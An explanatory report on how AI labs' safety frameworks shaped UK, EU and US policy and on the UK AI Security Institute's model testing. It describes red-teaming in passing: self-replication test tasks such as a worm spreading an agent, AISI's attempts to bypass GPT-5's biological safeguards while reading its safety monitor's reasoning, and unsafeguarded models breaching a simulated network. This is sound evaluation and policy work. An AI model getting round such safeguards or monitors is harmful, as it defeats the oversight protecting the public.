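# How AI companies' safety frameworks shaped government policy: the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

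## What lab safety frameworks are, and how to tell whether a government relied on them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. It covers the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with a framework as of December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

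The frameworks cover frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. No law required the first companies to write them. Since then, the UK, the European Union and three US states have each adopted policies that resemble them, some voluntary and some binding.

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and will delay the model if necessary. A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk, such as blocking harmful requests or protecting a model's files from theft. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y includes preventing consumers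 from easily getting that help. If-then commitments appeal partly because people can agree to them while disagreeing about the danger. People who think the capability is imminent expect safeguards soon, while people who think it is decades away expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Two months before the first framework, companies had made a looser set of promises. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight of them. The companies would:

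- test models with internal and external "red teams" (people who try to make a model do harm), looking at biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders
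- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
- help users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks
- publish reports on what significant new models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Nothing in the list covers what a company must do when a red team finds something alarming. A company could have tested a model, learned that it helped with bioweapons, published a summary and released the model anyway without breaking the commitments to test and report. Commitments that mentioned particular models also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

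The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action. Researchers later scored how well the companies had kept their commitments.

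### Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy

A week after that second round, on 19 September, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker in practice. Most of the document is about the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3.

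A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. A model met Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold if it satisfied either of two conditions. The first was that access to the model substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already offer. The second was that the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic counted a capability as present even if bringing it out required further training, provided that training cost less than 1% of the original. It included this clause because someone who stole a model could cheaply train it to stop refusing requests.

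For the self-copying branch, Anthropic described tests based on five placeholder tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads a language-model agent across badly secured machines, and another was to set up a counterfeit of Anthropic's own service that steals customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it would reach the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Biological weapons had no comparable test yet. Anthropic said it was developing one with outside experts, and conceded that there were disagreements even about which threats to model. The biological weapons branch, which governments would come to care about most, therefore depended on how the word "substantially" was interpreted. Karnofsky later judged it similar in spirit to his own example but less specific.

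The timing of tests matters because a model gains abilities during training, and a test at the end may come too late. Anthropic promised to test every time "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is, roughly, the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods. The company also aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail them with a sixfold margin in effective compute left before it became dangerous. A model that barely passes one test can then grow fourfold before the next, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for training to continue while that test is run.

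Crossing the threshold would trigger two sets of safeguards. Containment measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model. They required security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company. They included automated detection of misuse, prompt repair of newly found weaknesses, and a red-teaming exercise in which world-class experts tried and failed to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's announcement contrasted this last requirement with a commitment merely to perform red-teaming, which is what the White House text had contained.

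If tests flagged a model before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the tests had been too cautious. If they had, it would write better tests, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. For a model already past the threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and its chief executive and head of information security would help to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic could imagine loosening these restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

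METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised on the policy and published its own account of the idea a week later. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic's text was thinnest on accountability. A designated member of staff would report to the board every quarter, the board would approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a governing body of the company), and the company would publish test results where possible. External audits appeared only in a speculative sketch of ASL-4.

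### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differed

OpenAI published its version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, once for the model without safeguards and once with them. It would deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below.

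Anthropic fixed in advance the safeguards that a given capability would require, whereas OpenAI fixed how much risk could remain and left open how to reduce it to that level. OpenAI's approach is more flexible but harder for an outsider to verify, because the company itself scores the risk that remains after safeguards. Some of OpenAI's thresholds were more concrete than Anthropic's. A "high" score in biology, for example, could mean that a model would enable anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a biological threat. OpenAI still called its thresholds speculative. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the leadership.

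Google DeepMind's framework followed on 17 May 2024, when *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it on the company's website. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (Google DeepMind, 2024) defines "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and sets out tiers of security measures and tiers of deployment measures. The Carnegie Endowment noted in its comparison of the three frameworks that this one did not link the capability levels to the tiers. Google DeepMind would choose the mitigations case by case, and planned to work out the mapping later.

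| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including at any rise of more than twofold | Aim: every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| What a crossed threshold triggers | Safeguards listed in advance | Whatever brings the remaining risk down to the permitted score | A response plan for the particular case |
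| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training, delay deployment | No deployment at "high"; at "critical", no further development except safety work | Put the model on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests |

All three companies have since revised their frameworks, and newer frameworks vary more widely. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve described deployment safeguards and accountability measures of some kind. A government that requires companies to publish "a framework" therefore asks for less than one that requires an if-then commitment.

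### From company policy to public rule

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that its RSP would give policymakers useful inspiration, and that rivals would adopt the same standard and begin to compete on solving safety problems, a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had originally hoped such policies might become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws.

METR was more guarded, calling RSPs a first step that worried labs could take by themselves and a testbed for later regulation, but not a substitute for it. It added that outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set themselves. METR revised the passage about regulation a month after publication because readers had worried that it was proposing RSPs as a replacement. In September 2024, Karnofsky imagined that voluntary commitments would spread for a year or two, formal standards and audits would come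 next, and regulation could start once the practices had proved workable, perhaps two years on.

Lawmakers did not wait for that order. The main events overlap:

- July 2023: seven companies make the White House commitments.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first RSP.
- Autumn 2023: the UK government asks leading companies for their safety policies in nine areas.
- November 2023: the UK launches its AI Safety Institute, since February 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI).
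- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. On 21 May the UK and South Korean governments announce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force.
- July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
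- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315.
- August 2026: the European Commission's AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

### Four questions about reliance

Where a rule came from doesn't determine whether it depends on companies' promises. A government relies on those promises if it leaves companies to supply all the content that matters, even if it drafts every sentence of the rule itself. It does not rely on them if it copies a company's text word for word and then enforces it with its own inspectors. We can use four questions to judge how far a rule relies on companies' promises.

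1. Who sets the thresholds? A legislature or regulator can fix the capability at which safeguards become compulsory, or it can tell each company to choose its own.
2. Who checks, and with what access? The checker may be the company's staff, an auditor whom the company pays, or a public body. Reading a published document is a much weaker check than testing a model before release or inspecting internal records.
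3. What follows a breach? The answer may be nothing at all, bad publicity, a fine, or an order to take the model off the market.
4. Who can change the text? If the company can, then even a legal duty to follow its framework is only as strict as the current wording.

Anthropic's experience with the RSP is an example of full reliance. The version history on its website (Anthropic 2026, last updated in May) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the company had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It published them and extended the policy's interval between tests from three months to six.

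These were small failings, and Anthropic was candid about them. But Anthropic had set the deadline, found that it had missed it, decided how much that mattered and then rewritten the rule. The page lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite that February. A public rule reduces reliance on the company only if it makes someone else responsible for setting the requirements, detecting breaches, judging how serious they are or changing the rule.

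### Evidence of influence

Tracing where a rule came from takes a different sort of evidence. The most obvious is shared wording, which is strongest when the words are odd or specific. In the White House text, companies promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The same twelve words appear in Anthropic's RSP two months later, in a passage that refers back to the company's earlier commitments. This shows beyond reasonable doubt that Anthropic borrowed the wording from the government document.

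A shared idea is much weaker evidence of reliance, because it doesn't show who learned from whom. METR places clauses from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 beside excerpts from the companies' frameworks, and all of them use thresholds based on what a model can do. But the terms differ. The EU's drafters wrote of "systemic risk tiers", while Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels.

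Dates can rule out a source that did not yet exist, but they are weak evidence that one text drew on another. Anthropic credited METR with originating the responsible scaling framework, yet METR's account of it came out a week after Anthropic's policy, so publication dates alone would wrongly suggest that METR was responding to Anthropic. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments and planned to discuss it at the summit, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. With a gap that short, people were probably drafting both texts at the same time, so the order of publication means little.

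Statements by the people who did the drafting are better evidence, especially when they acknowledge borrowing from others. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' responsible scaling policies in its framework, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their influence. An organisation's claims to have influenced others deserve more suspicion. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the principles behind its RSP and similar voluntary standards had helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. That may well be right, but Anthropic benefits from the credit, so the claim needs support from the officials and legislators who wrote those texts.

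People carry ideas between institutions too. METR expected as early as 2023 that staff who had put company frameworks into practice would be valuable hires for regulators. A move from a lab to a government body, or back, shows that the knowledge was available, but not whether or how the person used it. Conversations are similarly inconclusive evidence. Karnofsky thanked people at METR, the UK institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy for a year of discussions about if-then commitments, so any of them could have picked up a phrase from any other.

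The larger difficulty is that all these groups drew on common sources. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both based their security measures on work by the think tank RAND, so their texts would resemble each other on that subject even if neither company had read the other's. Academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a similar proposal when they recommended if-then commitments in a 2024 policy paper in *Science*, as *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* recounts.

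Governments were also among the sources. The first page of Anthropic's RSP credits METR and "emerging government policy proposals on responsible AI development in the UK, EU, and US". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's reply to the British government, welcomed the government's support for such policies and added that "this" had motivated the RSP's publication. It is unclear whether "this" means the government's advocacy or Anthropic's own wish to see every frontier developer adopt such a policy, and a company writing to a government has reason to be polite. Google DeepMind wrote that a wider conversation about "Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed its framework. That was the British government's name for the idea, which was on the programme of the UK's summit in November 2023, six months before the framework came out.

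## The UK's 2023 request for company safety policies

In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to leading AI companies asking them to set out their safety policies. The government was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's website, lists five objectives for the summit, including discussing what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer.

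The first answers went to the government privately. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* reproduces answers the company had sent by letter on 5 October. The companies published their policies on 27 October, the same day the government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The government's accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Inflection was added late.

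On 9 November, ministers told Parliament that the companies had published their policies in response to the government's paper (*Update on the AI Safety Summit*, UK Parliament website, 2023). But Anthropic, at least, had answered three weeks before the paper came out. Some companies may have seen drafts, because the government consulted companies, academics and civil society groups while writing it. Even so, the companies were answering Donelan's letter rather than the finished list of practices, which researchers soon used to assess them.

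The government described the paper's contents as a potential menu for a very small number of developers. It wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that companies would be best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

### Where the nine areas came from

The paper covers nine areas of safety policy, and the government was open about where most of them came from.

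| Area | Origin, according to the government | One of the practices listed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | An "emerging framework" | Decide in advance what level of risk will trigger further safeguards |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Company commitments of July 2023 | Let independent evaluators test a model before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Company commitments of July 2023 | Give authorities details of a model before, during and after training |
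| Security controls, including securing model weights | Company commitments of July 2023 | Protect against insiders as well as hackers |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Company commitments of July 2023 | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Company commitments of July 2023 | Explore watermarks that survive attempts to remove them |
| Research on the risks of AI | Company commitments of July 2023 | Build tools that defend against harm from the company's own models |
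| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Government's suggestion | Prepare to withdraw a model quickly |
| Data input controls and audits | Government's suggestion | Remove training data likely to create dangerous capabilities |

The July commitments are the eight that companies had made to the White House. The British list covers seven of them in six areas, combining information sharing with public reporting. It omits the promise to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change, but Google DeepMind addressed it anyway in a section called "AI for Good".

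So in six of the nine areas, the UK was asking companies to account for promises they had already made to another government. But the detailed suggestions in each area often went further than those promises. In July, companies had agreed to share information about risks with governments. The British paper suggested that before training began, a company should describe the planned model and its computing power to the authorities, and justify why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. It also suggested giving outside evaluators enough time, the ability to train the model further themselves, and access to a version without its safety mitigations, so they could see what users could do if they got round the safeguards.

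### Responsible capability scaling beside Anthropic's RSP

Responsible capability scaling, another name for the if-then commitment, was the one area with no counterpart in the July commitments. The government divided it into seven practices, most of which have a close match in the RSP that Anthropic had published five weeks earlier.

| Practice in the government's paper | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 |
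|---|---|
| Assess risks before developing and deploying a model, and keep monitoring them | Yes, but only for catastrophic risks |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Yes, through the AI Safety Levels |
| Commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, then reassess the remaining risk | Yes for ASL-3, with expert red-teaming as the check on what remains |
| Fit the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment | Yes, with separate measures for possessing a model and for using it |
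| Prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready | Yes, including financial planning for a pause |
| Share details of the process with governments and other companies | Partly: incident disclosure to other labs at ASL-3, but no routine reports to governments |
| Set up internal accountability and outside verification | Internal accountability yes; outside audits only as an early idea for ASL-4 |

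The first five rows contain the core of the RSP: thresholds fixed in advance, safeguards tied to each threshold, and readiness to stop. The government also recommended "buffer" thresholds, set low enough that a company would act before a model became dangerous. Anthropic had already designed its tests to leave a sixfold margin. The government's advice on pausing was mostly practical. It suggested, for example, that companies warn customers that their access might be reduced, and draw up plans to limit the disruption. Anthropic had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to let its partners keep the models they already had.

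The government's clearest addition was that a company should inform the authorities when a model met a risk threshold, along with the safeguards it proposed, and again before deployment, once it had put those safeguards in place and reassessed the risk. Under the RSP, Anthropic had to report test results promptly to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not have to tell a government that a model had crossed ASL-3. Anthropic mentioned public authorities in two places, saying it would work with law enforcement or national security bodies on the most serious cases of misuse and would consult governments before loosening the policy in an extreme emergency.

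The other large gap was outside verification. The government wanted third parties to be able to confirm that a company was carrying out its scaling policy as intended, for example through independent audits. It also took a wider view of risk than Anthropic did. Its example of a threshold was a significant increase in the risk of cyberattacks or fraud, which is far less severe than thousands of deaths. And it suggested that companies might accept a risk only once they had reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase that came from British health and safety regulation rather than from AI companies.

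The government also wanted thresholds precise enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Anthropic's test for self-copying came close to this standard, because anyone who ran the five tasks could count the passes. The company's misuse threshold, a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe, fell far short of it.

In *Responsible Scaling*, a paper for the think tank IAPS, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) checked the RSP against the parts of the government's guidance that they considered essential for preventing catastrophe. The RSP did well on committing to safeguards and on pausing, but poorly on alerting governments, external verification and verifiable thresholds.

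Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed replacing vague thresholds with numbers from other industries, where regulators limit how often an accident may kill 1,000 people or more. In the survey they used, the limits ranged from one such event in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Anthropic's tentative misuse threshold for ASL-4 was the point at which AI became the primary source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. One estimate puts the chance of a bioweapons disaster on this scale, without any help from AI, above 1% a year. AI would have to match that figure to reach the threshold, which makes the threshold at least a hundred times looser than the loosest industrial limit. The threshold would also loosen as the background risk rose. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI could climb to 10% before ASL-4 applied. Anderson-Samways and colleagues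 therefore suggested absolute limits, somewhere in the industrial range for ASL-4 and a hundred times stricter for ASL-3.

The arithmetic is a fair criticism of "primary source of risk", and a number would make it clear what Anthropic was promising. But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million annual chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and two experts with the same test results could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. Anderson-Samways and colleagues admitted that very low probabilities are hard to measure, called their figures tentative and wanted a government or industry body to set the standard eventually. To tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise, observers would still need something like the self-copying test, with tasks they can run and results they can count.

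### What the companies replied

Anthropic could simply point to its RSP, which it described as a set of protocols that it was adopting unilaterally.

OpenAI was still preparing its policy when it replied to the request. OpenAI (2023) listed the risks that the policy would track and promised a range of actions to protect against catastrophe, but did not specify what would trigger them. It also described a Deployment Safety Board, already running jointly with Microsoft, which had reviewed GPT-4 and had to approve the release of models above a certain capability. The board did not decide whether to train a model. OpenAI declined to call its policy a "responsible scaling" policy, arguing that better algorithms can make capabilities jump without any increase in scale. This disagreement was about terminology, since Anthropic's definition of scaling explicitly included algorithmic improvements.

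Google DeepMind (2023) described its existing governance at length, including ethics principles from 2018, a standard assessment for each model and a council of senior leaders that recommends whether to proceed. For future models, the company was exploring a system of risk categories with recommended safeguards for each. It would assign a model to a category before training, by comparing the model's projected performance with that of earlier models, and the safeguards for that category would apply by default. A team that wanted to relax them would have to make its case to an expert committee. This would put the burden of proof on the people who wanted fewer safeguards, whereas under the RSP a test had to detect danger before stricter safeguards applied. But Google DeepMind was still studying the idea, thought that the models of the time were unlikely to need such methods, and committed to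 no threshold.

Meta mostly described what it had already done, especially for Llama 2, whose weights it had released for download. It listed the kinds of harmful request its red teams had tried, and reported that tests for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons had produced only marginal findings, which it had mitigated. On several topics it repeated nearly the same few sentences and then restated the relevant White House commitment. It also defended open release, arguing that thousands of outside contributors find and fix risks faster than one company can.

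### How researchers scored the replies

Four days after publication, 15 researchers released scores for the companies' replies through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues) scored each company on the 42 practices in the government's paper, with 2 points for meeting a practice, 1 for maybe meeting it and 0 for failing, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score. The review left out Inflection.

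| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Training data; it seemed to think the question was about user data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy on scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Short answers; no commitment to outside audits |
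| Meta | 48% | F | Securing model weights and monitoring misuse |

Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model rapidly in a worst case. None did particularly well on sharing information with governments. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", so the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too vaguely.

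The percentages gave every practice equal weight, and responsible capability scaling accounted for only seven of the 42. A company that met none of those seven but all the others would have scored 83%, more than Anthropic. Microsoft tied for second place, although it answered the question about scaling by referring to another company's unpublished document. Meta's low mark partly reflects its decision to release its models' weights, because a company can't filter or monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. The government had acknowledged this, and wrote its section on misuse mainly for models that stay on the developer's servers. The reviewers called their work a rapid review, published their spreadsheet and invited readers to change the scores.

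They also treated the paper as a standard that companies should meet. The government had avoided doing this, and said in its press release that nobody had yet established best practices for frontier AI safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders want an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, gave a harsher assessment. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares would have given every company an F. He and his colleague Matthew Gray still ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest. They put Amazon second to last and Meta last, agreeing with the Leverhulme group about the weakest replies. Gray found that there was often little to evaluate unless a company argued with the question or gave a plainly bad answer. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security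 flaws and another up to $20,000, and he couldn't tell whether the difference mattered. He thought a serious judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records.

Soares's main complaint about the request was that it lacked independent risk assessment. That is a little unfair to the longer paper, in which the government recommended outside evaluators and audits at some length. But neither document provided for the stronger measure he wanted, a panel of actuaries who would estimate how dangerous each lab was so that nobody had to rely on the company's own claims.

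### Copying or pressure?

Some evidence suggests that the government based responsible capability scaling on Anthropic's RSP. The core of the two is the same, and their names differ by one word. In its press release, the UK Government said that several companies were already putting scaling policies into action, though only one had published such a policy. Anthropic credited the framework behind the RSP to METR and to Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. Christiano also sat on the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, as ministers told Parliament on 19 September, the same day that Anthropic published the RSP.

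The dates make direct copying less certain. Anthropic's letter of 5 October already welcomed the government's support for responsible capability scaling, so officials were promoting the idea within 16 days of the RSP's publication. They may have started before the RSP came out, since Donelan's letter was also sent in September. A common source seems more likely to me than direct copying from Anthropic, and Christiano and METR are the obvious candidates. However, Christiano's seat on an advisory board doesn't show that he contributed to the paper.

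The list included practices that no company met, which is the larger problem with the copying theory. Officials can't have found those practices in the companies' policies, and the government wrote that some of its material came from academia and civil society. It more likely wanted to use the practices of the most forthcoming companies, plus some additions, to press the others. Seven companies had to answer the same questions in public on the same day, and anyone could see who had no answer. At the summit, Anthropic's chief executive presented the RSP (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*), and one roundtable discussed what developers should do to scale capability responsibly (UK Government, 2023, chairs' summaries).

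The UK's request put only weak pressure on companies. OpenAI published its framework within two months and Google DeepMind within seven, but both were already working on one when they replied, so the request can at most have sped them up. Meta had the most work left and didn't publish a framework until February 2025. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) then cited a different promise, the one the company had made at the Seoul summit.

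### How far the UK relied on the companies

The companies set the thresholds. The government described what a good threshold would look like and recommended that companies consult the authorities when setting one, but it did not name any capability that would require safeguards.

No public body checked the replies against the companies' conduct. The Leverhulme group and MIRI, both outsiders, relied mostly on what the companies had chosen to write. The government did announce its AI Safety Institute the day before the replies came out, and governments at the summit agreed that they had a role in seeing that external testing took place. The UK Government called this a move away from leaving judgements about safety solely to the companies.

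Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the paper or for breaking the policies they had just published. A group of academics gave Meta an F, but the company faced no worse consequence.

The government expected to revise its list regularly, but each company controlled its own policy. OpenAI also changed its reply. The version that MIRI quoted in October 2023 called the forthcoming document a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", while a later version calls it the Preparedness Framework.

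## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Christiano advised, and became a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Sunak later said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The companies had more or less done so in October 2023, when each reported on its own policies.

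AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the labs' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It also cannot fine a company or delay a release.

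At the launch, ministers expected the institute to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control over AI. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, narrowed that remit on 14 February 2025, when he announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Safety" in the institute's name would become "Security". In a letter to a Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had also set up a team to study criminal misuse. He kept loss of control in the remit because some risks might come from the models themselves.

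The new remit is closer to that of the companies' safety frameworks, which had also left bias to other policies.

### Which models companies have shared

At the Bletchley summit, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next versions of their models, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. They also agreed to work with the new institute on testing before deployment. Ministers did not say how long before release the institute would receive a model, what form it would receive the model in, or what would count as a refusal.

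The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 5 February 2024 that it had begun pre-deployment testing. But in April, Politico reported that three of the four major developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not given it access to models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. At the end of the year, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

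In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI much deeper access to its systems. The law firm Burges Salmon describes repeated attempts by AISI to bypass the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. AISI had "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse dangerous requests, and could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's automated safety monitor. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its filters.

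AISI later signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and Microsoft agreed to submit models for pre-deployment testing, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive it, and published its findings six days after the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had received both Mythos and a related model, Fable, before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that the UK was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

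A month later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* says AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had the model. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their reviews.

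Access resumed after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

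So AISI needs the goodwill of both the companies and the US government. A warning had come in June, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the order less than three weeks later, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes. The companies' safety frameworks don't protect against this, because a company can fully follow its own framework while obeying a US government request to deny the British access.

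### A test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale two weeks earlier. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

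The network belongs to a fictional firm doing sensitive research. It has three separate Windows domains, for the corporate, management and research sides of the business. AISI built it with a security company, SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped to review the design. Test networks often contain a planted route for the attacker to find, but this one had none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out how the test worked:

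- OpenAI's models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.
- Each model started on a computer loaded with standard hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no password for it.
- Its only instruction was to gain control of the research domain by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password.
- Nobody helped it along the way.
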